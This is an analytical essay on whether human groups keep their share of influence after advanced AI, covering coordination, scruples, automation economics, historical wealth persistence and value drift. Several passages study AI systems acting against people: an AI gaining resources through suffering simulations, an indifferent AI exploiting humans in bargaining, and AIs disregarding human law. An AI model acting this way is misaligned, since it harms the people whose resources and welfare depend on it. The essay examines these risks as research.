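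Groups that don't want to risk losing everything could divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly and negotiate later about how to use them. They could also own the proceeds together and vote to overrule certain uses, or leave some decisions to a party they all trust. Christiano noted that many of these arrangements work much better among people who have similar preferences, or who at least trust one another not to demand payment for not doing something terrible.

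Christiano expected groups with different aims to move towards arrangements where no further change would benefit everyone, though he admitted bargaining could fail. Dai replied that this seemed equivalent to saying coordination is easy in the long run, when it might be hard, especially on a cosmic scale. He added that the economist Robin Hanson considers governance hard, which would count against Christiano's remedies. Dai thought either view could be right.

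AI systems might not find merging easy either. Each would have to check that the new system had the agreed goal and that its partner hadn't secretly held back resources. If they couldn't, they would need inspections and penalties much as people do, and their simple goals would give them less of an advantage.

### Scruples

Some groups may fall behind because they refuse to use methods that others will use. Christiano mentions this in the eleventh of his ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. People care about how they gain resources as well as how much they gain, so an agent that doesn't care how it gains them could pull ahead. Suppose two groups start equally rich, but one refuses to use methods that harm other people. If its wealth grows at 4 per cent a year and the other group's at 5, it will hold about 28 per cent of their combined wealth after a century.

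Scruples can also limit how people defend themselves. Christiano thought that, in an extreme case, an AI could protect people by putting them in cold storage and reviving them later. He thought this almost certainly wouldn't be necessary, but expected most people to be very unhappy in a world where it was.

In a more disturbing example from Dai, the best way for an AI to gain resources might be to run huge numbers of programs that suffer, which many people would refuse to do. An AI might choose such a method so that people wouldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible, because the AI would also slow itself down unless it found a cruel method that worked about as well as the best harmless one.

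Researchers have measured how honesty affects an AI model's ability to persuade. Costello and colleagues told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, its effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against them. When it argued against the theories, its effect was 11 points instead of 12.9, a change that could be due to chance. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that telling a model to make up information didn't significantly change how persuasive it was. A group with a true case therefore seems to lose little by being honest. But even the model told to be truthful persuaded some people of conspiracy theories, probably by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

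If a majority bans a harmful method and can enforce the ban, nobody gains an advantage from using it. Everyone may grow more slowly, but groups with scruples no longer lose their share of influence by refusing to use the method. Christiano thought strong scruples would probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority agreed to "crush anyone unscrupulous". He mostly expected the problem to be small, because what people want in the short term is largely compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he wasn't confident.

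A ban helps a group only if the majority shares its moral objections. Suppose 5 per cent of people refuse to use AI systems as workers because they think the systems may be conscious. The other 95 per cent are unlikely to give up their AI workers for this group's sake. The group can then either follow its conscience and steadily lose influence, or keep its share by doing what it believes is wrong.

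### When only human groups compete

If every AI were aligned, none would have a goal that nobody chose. Some people could still give their AI a fixed goal and tell it to ignore them if they later changed their minds. This would appeal more to zealots than to people unsure what they wanted, so persuasion might still work better on some groups than on others. Some ideologies might also still spread more easily, and suppliers could still decide which views their models promote.

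The advantage from coordination would probably shrink, since most human groups have complicated values and are uncertain about the long run. Christiano thought a large group with shared, explicit values could in theory put others at a disadvantage even without AI, but that such a group was relatively unlikely to become a major force. A dictatorship might have a similar advantage, because its AI systems would need to follow only one person's wishes.

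Alignment would do little to reduce the advantage a group gains from making threats or lacking scruples, because an aligned AI serves its user's aims, however ruthless they are. Alignment could even make threats more believable, because an AI that always obeyed its ruler would carry out an order to destroy a city that a human officer might refuse.

Gains and losses among human groups would cancel out in humanity's combined share unless someone carried out a threat. A large group could often protect its share by banning a harmful method or disarming whoever used it, but a small group would need others to do this for it.

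## What happens to people whose influence comes from their work?

Even if every group could copy every strategy immediately and equally well, copying would at best preserve the share of influence each group started with. Many people start with little besides their ability to work, and AI may make that ability worth much less.

Suppose a group does half of all work and owns 5 per cent of all capital, which means productive property such as machines, buildings and computers. If workers receive 60 per cent of all income and owners of capital receive the other 40, the group's share of income is

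0.5 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 32%

If machines take over all the work and labour's share of income falls to zero, the group receives 5 per cent of income. If it copies other groups' strategies perfectly from then on, it keeps that 5 per cent. Even if labour's share only halves, to 30 per cent, the group's share drops to 18.5 per cent.

This group owned 5 per cent of capital before and after, so it did not lose influence by investing worse than others, and a measure of wealth alone would miss the loss. Humans as a whole also lose very little. If an unaligned AI owned 1 per cent of capital and humans initially did all the paid work, the human share of income would fall from 99.6 per cent to 99. The every-group claim therefore fails, but the majority claim still holds unless AI systems come to own themselves and keep what they earn.

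The group could protect itself by buying capital while its wages last. Suppose all capital is worth four years of total income. If the group spends a quarter of its income each year buying capital from others, its share of all capital grows by about 2 percentage points a year and reaches a quarter after ten years. But the group needs ten years' warning and enough income to spare, and prices may rise once investors anticipate the change.

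According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, often because they have borrowed against future wages. If those wages disappeared, the debts would remain. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no company shares. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in housing, and an ordinary house doesn't help build or run robots.

Countries could face the same problem. Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, largely by importing machines and methods that made their workers more productive. Copying has worked for them, but it depends on better equipment making labour more valuable. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this catch-up growth, leaving countries' incomes per person roughly proportional to the capital they start with.

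### What happens to wages under full automation?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide human work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. Over time, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. If there is no upper limit to the complexity of human work, and enough of it is very complex, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

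Wages can also collapse before machines can do every task. Suppose there are four machines for every worker, and each machine is as productive as a worker at any task it can do. Production needs some of every task. While machines can do fewer than 80 per cent of the tasks, they are all used on those tasks and workers are scarce in the rest, so wages are high. Once machines can do more than 80 per cent, there are too many workers for the remaining tasks. Some have to compete with machines, and wages fall to what a machine earns. With nine machines per worker, this happens at 90 per cent. Wages therefore depend on whether automation, which takes tasks away from people, outpaces investment, which adds machines that still need people for the other tasks.

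Korinek and Suh simulated several versions of this race. When machines became able to do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grew up to ten times as fast as in a business-as-usual case, but wages collapsed. According to the summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), wages in the 20-year case rose at first, then collapsed before automation was complete. In another simulation, a burst of automation made wages collapse, but they recovered once investment caught up, because some tasks remained hard to automate.

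Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less gloomy about wages but reaches the same conclusion about shares. He assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Machines then take over all "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing. People may keep some other work, perhaps in the arts or hospitality. For either kind of work, nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the job.

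If H is the computing power needed to replace everything people do, and Q is the computing power the economy has, then

labour's share of income ≤ H / (Q + H)

The limit on labour's share is 50 per cent when computers have as much capacity as all human workers, 10 per cent when they have nine times as much, and 1 per cent when they have 99 times as much. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the world's computers match at most 100,000 brains, so the limit is still far from having any effect. He cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, at which point labour's share would be practically zero.

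Restrepo finds that average wages are higher after AGI than before it, whereas Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse. This disagreement matters a lot for living standards but hardly at all for the strategy-stealing assumption, which is about shares of influence.

### Could labour's share really fall to zero?

Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality depends on how easily machines can replace workers. They compare the owners of capital to people who own the only oases in a desert. If the oasis owners all dig more wells, water becomes so cheap that their total income falls and everyone else benefits. They say capital has worked this way so far but would stop once robots needed no workers.

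The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital can replace labour. When it is constant, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes in proportion to

(capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

This table shows what happens to labour's share if it starts at 60 per cent:

| σ | Capital per worker grows tenfold | Capital per worker grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 94% | 99% |
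| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 13% | 1.5% |

Trammell and Patel and their critic at Economic Forces agree that σ has been below 1 and that AI could raise it above 1, but they disagree about whether capital would then keep growing. Economic Forces points out that people stop adding machines when the return, after allowing for wear and obsolescence, falls below what they require for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year. Shortages of land or energy would lower the return, and so would rapid progress, because it makes last year's AI lose value. A robot that earns 40 per cent of its price each year but loses 37 per cent of its value returns only 3 per cent. Capital's share might then settle at 50, 60 or 70 per cent.

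Economic Forces describes another route to a zero share, in which machines replace workers perfectly and labour becomes worthless however much capital there is. In Korinek and Suh's model and in Restrepo's, however, workers still earn what an equivalent machine earns, and their share approaches zero only as machines multiply. So the dispute is mainly about how much capital would accumulate. Even the moderate outcome, in which capital's share is 70 per cent, would hurt the group in the opening example, whose share of total income would fall from 32 per cent to 18.5.

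In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi objects that Trammell and Patel's forecast relies on several unlikely assumptions, including that the world stays stable and people can still pass wealth to their descendants. If he is right, owning capital might not protect people either.

Trammell later examined another way for labour to keep its share, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Some goods have to come from a person, such as a concert by human musicians. In one of his examples, people can never get more than a tenth as much satisfaction from human labour as from machine-made goods. But human labour is limited, while machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing. With one unit of each, labour receives 9 per cent of spending. Its share rises to 52 per cent with five units of machine-made goods, and to almost 99 per cent with ten.

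Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Other things, including land, will stay scarce too, and some things, such as weapons and advertising, stay valuable because people compete over them. People may also prefer to spend an evening on better entertainment made by machines than at a concert. If labour did keep a sizeable share, most of it might go to a few stars. Americans now spend 1.1 per cent of national income on arts, entertainment and recreation, and wages in that industry come to less than 0.6 per cent. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies could reserve jobs such as priest or judge for people, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing.

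The figures on labour's share don't yet show whose forecast is right. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share has stayed at around 60 per cent in the United States for more than a century, and Trammell and Patel report that capital's share in rich countries has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent. Both sides would expect this while production needed workers. Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI might give earlier warning, but it is a poor measure of labour's share. People who lose such jobs may find others, and labour's share can fall without any job losses if profits grow faster than wages.

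### Does political power depend on being useful?

Workers can strike, and a government that needs their taxes or wants them as soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has limited even very cruel regimes, which eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet their people's basic needs. Some economists explain the spread of democracy in a similar way. As Trammell and Patel describe the argument, industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, and political power followed. If so, people might lose the vote after losing their economic importance. An army of robots would also make a revolt much easier to put down.

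People could begin to lose the influence their work gives them before machines can do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in skills they think AI will soon replace, which would make the replacement come sooner.

The usual reply is that votes, property and law can survive even if the need for people's work, which helped create them, disappears. Retired people keep their votes and savings, although their former employers no longer need them. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to make them work hard, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Trammell and Patel compare the balance of power to physical fitness, which people used to get from their jobs and now have to get from a gym. Societies might have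 to deliberately maintain the balance that work once provided.

They also suggest that ordinary people could have power through their ability to cause damage, even if nobody needs their work. This is a dangerous basis for democracy, because the weapons that would make a government listen to its citizens could also let a few people kill a great many. A government with loyal robots would also have a strong reason to disarm everyone else.

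Retired people are a more encouraging case, but they live among workers who expect to retire themselves and who staff the courts and the police. If AI did those jobs, people's rights would depend on whoever or whatever directed the AI.

### Bargaining with an AI that no longer needs people

Aydin Mohseni studies this situation in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In his model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and AI makes each unit more productive in human hands. Humans need some share, h, to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for them will agree to give them more than h only if

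h < d + c

Here d is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation, and c is the loss that humans can impose if talks fail, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive, so that humans need a tenth of them. If the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without people, a good deal is possible. If it would lose only 4 per cent, and humans could do damage worth another 3 per cent, no such deal exists. Damage of a fixed size also becomes a smaller share of the AI's output as the AI becomes more productive.

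Even an AI that depends on people may treat them badly. With enough bargaining power, it would give them only enough to keep them working, or as much as they could get without a deal, whichever is more. Either amount could leave them worse off than they were before AI.

Competition between human groups makes this worse. Suppose an AI gains 30 units from having people run its power stations, and two towns could do this equally well. Each town would have 5 units without a deal. If one asks for 15, the other can offer 14, and they undercut each other until the winner gets only 5. Mohseni proves that identical suppliers always end up with what they would have had without an agreement, however much the AI needs the work. Copying is harmful here because a group loses its advantage once others learn to supply the same thing. The suppliers could avoid this by bargaining together, as workers in a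 trade union do.

A group that controls something nobody else can supply, such as advanced chips, is in a much stronger position. In an example that Mohseni computed, a small elite of this kind stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent of people. Everyone else starts to depend on the AI caring about them much earlier.

Once people have neither kind of leverage, they depend entirely on how much weight the AI gives to their welfare. If humans need a tenth of resources, Mohseni's formula requires a weight of at least 61 per cent from an AI that can produce 10 units of what it wants, and over 99 per cent from one that can produce 1,000. The exact figures depend on how he measures welfare. The required weight rises towards 100 per cent only if the AI's use for extra resources grows without limit compared with people's. An AI that was easily satisfied, or could get everything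 it wanted without taking what people own, might leave them alone.

Mohseni's conclusion depends on the assumption that AI will need people less as it improves. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful because he assumes the AI still has a use for what people produce. The AI trades with people if they can punish theft. If they can't, they may be able to move to a rival AI that takes less. An AI with no rivals would still leave people enough to keep producing if it was patient. If it had no long-term interest in people, they could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive unless it paid them in advance. These protections weaken as human output becomes less valuable to the AI, except where people can still punish it.

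Mohseni's test is also easier to pass than the claim that every group would keep its share of influence. If humans went from holding all resources to holding a tenth of them, they could be as well off as before AI and still have lost nine tenths of their share.

### When people control the AI

If every AI is aligned, the other party in Mohseni's model is the people who control the AI. The weight on human welfare then measures how much those people care about everyone else. Alignment removes the danger that the AI will pursue goals no human shares, but it doesn't restore workers' leverage. It may even reduce it, since an obedient AI will carry out orders that officials and soldiers could refuse.

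There is reason to expect human owners to treat other people better than an indifferent AI would. Most people care at least a little about others, and an owner who wants only a comfortable life has little use for extra wealth. A little generosity from very rich owners could keep everyone else comfortable. But it would not preserve anyone's share of influence, and people who depend on gifts have little say in what happens next. Some owners may also want things with no natural limit, such as military power or the spread of a religion.

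Giving every worker an aligned AI wouldn't solve the problem by itself. In the economy Restrepo models, income goes to whoever owns the computing power. A worker with an excellent AI but no computers would have to rent them, and competition would push the price of the AI's work down towards the rent. The AI could still help its user find investments, organise with other workers or press for new laws. This help would be most useful while employers and governments still need those workers.

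### Spreading ownership

The group in the opening example could regain its share of income through redistribution. Suppose it makes up half the population and all income now comes from capital. The government would have to take 60 per cent of that income, the share labour used to earn, and pay it out equally to everyone. The group would then receive half of the 60 per cent and a twentieth of the remaining 40, which adds up to the 32 per cent it had before.

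Such payments replace the income but not the independence that came with it, because the government can stop them. Trammell and Patel therefore want to spread ownership of capital. Besides a progressive tax on capital, they suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, possibly with a grant to every child at birth. They expect inheritance taxes to reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they spend. Governments could also help small investors pool their money, or encourage fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. The proportion of American corporate capital in private companies, which most people can't invest in, has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000.

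A tax on land and other natural resources would be easier to enforce, because owners can't move land abroad. But natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income, so even taxing away all of that income would raise far too little. Other capital gets easier to move as growth speeds up. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take less than a year.

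Economic Forces warns that a heavy tax on capital could lower wages while workers still need machines. Waiting until labour has lost its value would avoid the wage loss, but by then workers would have little leverage to obtain the tax. Mohseni finds the same problem in bargaining with an AI whose power is growing, because its promise to keep today's terms isn't believable unless something will still bind it later. He recommends securing binding commitments while people can still halt the transition. For workers, that would mean acquiring shares and legal rights to income before employers stop needing their labour.

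## How well have rich and powerful groups kept their shares in the past?

Workers who acquired shares and legal rights before their labour lost its value would have to keep them, perhaps for generations. Rich families have long tried to do the same, and economists have traced some of these families over almost 600 years.

The strategy-stealing assumption is about people with aligned AI, so it doesn't directly predict what happened to these families. The nearest historical version of the every-group claim is that when people are free to copy one another's ways of getting rich, each group and its heirs keep the share of wealth they started with. A fortune that shrinks or grows relative to others counts against this version. We can't test the majority claim against history in the same way, because people have never competed for resources with an AI whose goals no human chose.

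### Top shares, ranks and heirs' shares

Suppose three families own 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a town's wealth, and a century later the same families own 20, 50 and 30 per cent respectively. The richest family still owns half the wealth, but the family that began with half has fallen to third place and lost more than half of its share. If the families had instead ended up with 36, 33 and 31 per cent, all three would have kept their rank, although the first would have lost over a quarter of its share.

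Studies of lasting wealth may measure the share of the richest 1 per cent, whoever they are, the rank of particular families, or the share held by a fixed group and its heirs. Only the heirs' share directly tests the claim that every group keeps its share. It is also the hardest to measure, because it depends on both the number of heirs and how rich each one is. Suppose 1 per cent of the population owns 30 per cent of all wealth, and centuries later each of their heirs is 12 per cent richer than the average person. The heirs then own about 1.1 per cent of all wealth if they still make up 1 per cent of the population, and about 11 per cent if they make up 10 per cent.

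### Florentine families after six centuries

In 1427, the government of Florence surveyed the city's households for a new tax. The survey covered about 10,000 families with 1,900 surnames. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) looked for the same surnames in the city's tax records for 2011. They found about 800 of them, held by 52,000 taxpayers.

They first estimated how much people with each surname earned and owned in 1427, allowing for age and sex. They then tested whether people with surnames that belonged to rich families in 1427 were still better off in 2011. Someone whose surname ranked at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5 per cent more in 2011 than someone whose surname ranked at the 10th. For property wealth, the gap was 12 per cent.

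Economists usually express such results as an elasticity, the percentage by which descendants' wealth is higher when their ancestors' wealth is 1 per cent higher. If families kept the same relative wealth, the elasticity would be 1. In Florence it was about 0.04 for earnings and between 0.02 and 0.03 for wealth. At 0.03, if one family was 100 times as rich as another in 1427, its descendants would be only about 15 per cent richer than the other family's.

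Barone and Mocetti present this as surprisingly strong persistence, which it is by the usual standard. Studies of parents and children in modern Italy find an earnings elasticity of about 0.5. If each of 19 generations had passed on half of its advantage, about two millionths of the original advantage would have been left by 2011. Mobility must have been much lower before the 20th century, or families must have passed on advantages that a comparison of parents and children misses, such as help from grandparents. But the every-group claim requires much more persistence than this, and the old families fell well short of it unless their numbers grew enormously.

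People who share a surname may not be related, which probably makes the measured elasticity too low. When Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare or typically Florentine surnames, the link with 1427 became slightly stronger. They also randomly shuffled the modern surnames a million times, and less than 1 per cent of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one. Over half of the surnames from 1427 had no modern match, perhaps because those families died out or moved away. If the missing families had kept no advantage, the elasticities would fall to about 0.016 for earnings and 0.010 for wealth. These checks support the finding that some advantage lasted for six centuries, but the estimates all remain far below 1.

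The advantage lasted best in protecting descendants from becoming poor. Descendants of the richest third were less likely than others to be in the poorest third in 2011. More than two fifths of descendants of the poorest third by wealth were still in the poorest third. People were also slightly more likely to be lawyers, bankers or goldsmiths if people with their surname had done the same work in 1427.

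Barone and Mocetti cite research showing that economic inequality in the Florentine state increased from the late 14th to the late 18th century. So the rich as a class could grow stronger while particular families slowly lost their lead.

### English surnames and the speed of decline

In *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, Clark and Cummins (2015) used rare surnames to follow families over five generations, drawing on records of what 18,869 people with those surnames owned when they died. Families that were richer at the start still tended to be richer five generations later.

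Clark and Cummins could explain the pattern by assuming that each generation passed on an underlying advantage with an elasticity of 0.70 to 0.75, which is higher than the usual estimates from comparing individual parents with their children. One explanation is that a person's wealth depends partly on luck, which hides the family's more lasting position. Averaging over everyone with the same surname removes much of that luck.

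The difference between these elasticities becomes very large over several generations. This table shows how rich a typical heir would be, compared with an average person, if the founders were 100 times as rich as average:

| Generations later | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.725 | Elasticity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 28 times | 63 times |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 5.8 times | 29 times |
| 5 | 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 15 times |
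| 10 | Average | 1.2 times | 5 times |

The last column has some empirical support, because Barone and Mocetti cite a Swedish study that found an elasticity of around 0.9 at the extreme top. An average for the whole population can therefore hide much slower decline among the very richest families.

Other economists have criticised Clark's use of surnames. A surname can indicate a region, an ethnic group or a class that faced discrimination, as well as a family. Averaging by surname then measures how slowly such groups converge and misses the movement of individuals within them. Clark's work also concentrates on surnames that were unusually common among the elite or the very poor, where group differences are likely to be largest. Later studies didn't support some of his predictions. But a study of Iowa found no systematic difference between surname estimates and estimates from families linked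 one by one. Records of wealth at death leave out whatever people gave away while they were alive.

The criticism about groups is serious for anyone who wants to know a particular child's chances. It matters less for the claim that every group would keep its share, because slow convergence between groups is evidence that they partly kept their positions. But even if the estimate of 0.70 to 0.75 is right, the heirs in the table lose most of their lead within three generations.

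### Families that recovered from a sudden loss

Two cases suggest that elites can keep other advantages even after governments wipe out much of their inherited property. Inheriting property may therefore not be the only reason elite families decline slowly.

When the United States abolished slavery after the Civil War, slaveholders lost the wealth they had held in enslaved people. Bunk's *White Americans' Hold on Wealth Is Old, Deep, and Nearly Unshakeable* puts the losses of the largest slaveholding families at 38 per cent at the median and 75 per cent among the wealthiest. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compared white Southern households that had been equally wealthy in 1860 but had owned different numbers of slaves. Those with more slaves had lost substantially more by 1870. By 1900 their sons had almost entirely caught up with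 the sons of the other households, and by 1940 their grandsons had fully caught up.

Marriage and connections with other elite families may have helped. In an earlier version of the paper, Ager and colleagues reported that the sons of former slaveholders married into other former slaveholding families. Inherited skill in business seems to have mattered less. Outsiders can copy a way of running a farm, but they need prominent families to accept them before they can join their circle.

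The comparison is between the slaveholders and other Southern families that had been just as rich, so it doesn't show that the slaveholders regained their old share of American wealth. If all the rich families of the South fell behind the industrial North, a slaveholder's grandson could have caught up with his neighbours while both held a smaller share of the country's wealth than their grandfathers had.

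In the middle of the 20th century, China's new Communist government took land from landlords and rich peasants, and the Cultural Revolution later shut the children of the old elite out of much of the education system. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) used old local records and modern surveys to trace these families. It found that the revolutions made people more equal for a time, but that the grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite now earn about 16 per cent more than other people and have about 11 per cent more years of schooling.

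Alesina and colleagues point to knowledge and values that parents passed on, and to surviving ties between relatives. Inherited property can't explain much of the grandchildren's advantage, because the family land had gone. The advantage is also modest, since an income 16 per cent above average is far from a landlord's former position. The revolution destroyed most of the elite's share.

### How fortunes shrink

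The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have nearly always come from mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or deadly plagues. In Japan, the richest 1 per cent's share of all income fell from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945. The Black Death helped workers by killing so many people that landowners had to compete for the surviving workers.

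Scheidel's evidence is mostly about the share held by those at the top, so it doesn't show how often particular families lost their place in peaceful times. Lists of the richest people suggest that they often did. Only 34 of the 400 people on *Forbes* magazine's first list of the richest Americans, in 1982, were also on the 2014 list, according to *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015).

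This turnover exaggerates the loss of share. The wealth needed to join the list rose about twentyfold, from about $75 million in 1982 to $1.55 billion in 2014, while total household wealth in the United States grew only about sevenfold. Someone who had $75 million in 1982 and kept their share of national wealth would have had a little over $500 million in 2014, far too little for the list. Others left the list because they died and several heirs divided the fortune, but the family as a whole may have been as rich as before.

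Dividing a fortune can still reduce what each heir can do. Suppose each heir has two children and marries someone with no wealth. The inheritance per person halves every generation, so with 30 years between generations, the fortune has to grow by an extra 2.3 per cent a year to keep each heir as rich as the last. If the heirs marry people as rich as themselves, each child can inherit half of two fortunes, which is as much as each parent had. This is one reason marriages within an elite can preserve its wealth for so long.

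Spending can use up even a very large fortune. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his money in shipping and railways, left around $100 million when he died in 1877, and his main heir roughly doubled it. Later generations spent lavishly on mansions and other luxuries. According to the family history *Fortune's Children*, none of the 120 descendants who met in 1973 was a millionaire.

Victor Haghani and James White calculate in *The Missing Billionaires* (2023) that if the rich American families of 1900 had bought a broad range of American shares and spent modestly, their heirs would now include thousands of billionaires. In fact, hardly any of today's billionaires trace their wealth back that far. Haghani and White argue that the families spent too much or took large risks with a few investments.

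This history is close to a test of why groups fail to match a good strategy. The strategy was simple and the families could afford it. Good advice might have stopped them from betting everything on one company, although nobody in 1900 knew that American shares would do so well. A family that had invested everything in Russian shares would have lost it all in 1917. AI advisers could make such mistakes rarer, but heirs would still have to choose between buying mansions and keeping their share of wealth.

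### Do the rich earn higher returns?

Shares of wealth also change if some owners consistently earn higher returns than others. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, examined 12 years of tax records for the population of Norway. The yearly return on net worth was 18 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of wealth than at the 10th before tax, and 10 points higher after tax. Part of this gap arises because people with little wealth often pay interest on loans that are large compared with what they own.

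Taking more risk also raises average returns. In *Rich Pickings?* (2020), Bach, Calvet and Sodini used detailed records of what Swedish households owned and found that richer households could expect higher returns mainly because they took more of the risk that affects the whole market. The richest 0.01 per cent could expect to beat safe investments by about as much as the stock market does. In the Norwegian study, Fagereng and colleagues found that risk wasn't the whole explanation. Returns differed even among people who held the same kind of asset, and some people did better year after year. They think that financial knowledge, talent for business and the size of a fortune all contribute.

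If the extra return is a reward for risk, other people can in principle copy the strategy by buying shares. But a family with small savings may need the money for rent before prices recover from a crash, and AI advice can't change that. Advice could reduce the part of the gap that comes from knowledge, but it would do little about investments open only to people who already have large fortunes or own the right business.

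Risk also helps to explain how the rich can gain as a class while many rich families lose. Suppose each of 16 equally rich families takes a separate gamble every generation, with equal chances of tripling its wealth or cutting it to a third. If the results exactly match the odds, their total wealth is 7.7 times as large after four generations. If everyone else's wealth has grown fivefold, the 16 families together have gained share, but 11 of them have lost share and one owns about two thirds of the group's wealth. Families could avoid this by pooling their risks, which index funds now make much easier than it was in 1900.

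### The comparison with aristocrats

In Britain, the landed aristocracy lost influence over several generations. Industry created new fortunes, and from the 1870s cheap grain from North America pushed down farm rents. Parliament introduced an estate duty in 1894, and in 1911 it removed the House of Lords' veto over most legislation. Many landowners sold large estates after the First World War.

In one reply to the gradual disempowerment argument, this history is reassuring. Aristocrats lost relative power, but the economy was growing, so they didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people became much better off. People might likewise lose influence to AI systems but still live comfortably through peaceful trade, with the law protecting their property.

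The example supports the claim that a group can lose its share without becoming poor. But the landowners did lose share, and many could have kept more of it. Those who owned coal mines or land under growing cities often did well, and any landowner could sell fields and buy railway shares. Some did, but others kept their estates for the status and way of life, giving up influence for something else they wanted, as a family does when it spends on mansions.

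British aristocrats also lost power under conditions that an AI economy might not reproduce. They lived among people who still wanted their land, their titles and their children as marriage partners, and the courts kept protecting their property after the aristocracy no longer dominated Parliament. Russian aristocrats, by contrast, lost their property, and sometimes their lives, within a few years of 1917. Critics of the comparison ask why a far more capable AI would respect human laws, when humans took over chimpanzee habitat without a treaty. They also expect AI systems to manage capital better than people, which would shift wealth to the AI systems even if nobody broke the law.

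### When heirs keep the money and change the aims

A family can keep its whole share of wealth and still fail to achieve what its founder wanted, because values drift from one generation to the next. This is the second failure on Christiano's list. For example, if a woman founded a newspaper to support a party, her grandson may sell it, or use the family's money to support the opposing party.

Institutions also drift from their founders' aims, even when their endowments survive. The Ford family set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with money from the car company. Forty years later, Henry Ford's grandson, Henry Ford II, resigned from its board, complaining that the foundation had lost touch with the economic system that had made it possible.

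If each generation shares 80 per cent of the previous generation's aims and the changes accumulate, 33 per cent of the founder's aims remain after five generations and 11 per cent after ten. An AI that copied its goals exactly into each successor would keep all of them. That alone doesn't raise the AI's share, but the share grows if human heirs adopt the AI's goals and none of its successors abandon them. Suppose the AI starts with 1 per cent of all resources, and in each generation 1 per cent of the remaining resources passes to people who have adopted its goals. After ten generations, about 10.5 per cent of all resources are behind the AI's goals.

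A change of aims isn't always a loss, because flexible influence is meant to let people change their minds. Few people would now call it a failure that a slaveholder's grandson moved away from his grandfather's values and supported civil rights. A change in the heirs' aims harms a group by its own standards only if the group's members would reject that change after careful thought. Historical studies of wealth can't measure this, since tax records show only what people owned.

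### What AI could change

Most of the decline in these studies happened over several generations, through division among children, marriage to poorer people, careless heirs or changes in what families valued. An owner who lived for many centuries, as Trammell and Patel imagine, would avoid the first three. The owner's values could still change, and would have more time to do so.

AI managers could also make institutions much more stable. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers whether AGI would let people build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for a very long time. Human trustees die, and their successors may read the founder's instructions differently, as the Ford Foundation's did. An AI trustee could preserve both the money and the aims. Forethought warns that such institutions could endanger humanity's whole future if their values are badly chosen and they can't adapt,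 but notes that preserving liberal democracy may require some of the same stability.

Faster growth would leave less time for fortunes to shrink. At 3 per cent a year, an economy takes about 234 years, or roughly eight generations, to grow a thousandfold. With an elasticity of 0.725, a family that began 100 times as rich as average would end that period only about 1.4 times as rich. At 30 per cent a year, the same growth takes 26 years, so the original owners might still be alive and hold their full advantage. But new technology would make old assets lose value sooner. Owners of year-old computer chips might have months to move their money into something else, compared with the decades British landowners had to move theirs out of farmland.

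An owner with a long life and perfect patience could still lose property to a government. England's monasteries had no heirs to divide their property, and over the centuries they accumulated a large part of the country's land. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed them and took their land.

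## If every group keeps its share, do people still steer the outcome?

Even if every group keeps the share of influence it started with, people could still end up with a future that none of them wanted. Shares only describe how groups divide influence or its benefits. They don't measure collective direction, which is people's ability to choose the overall outcome together.

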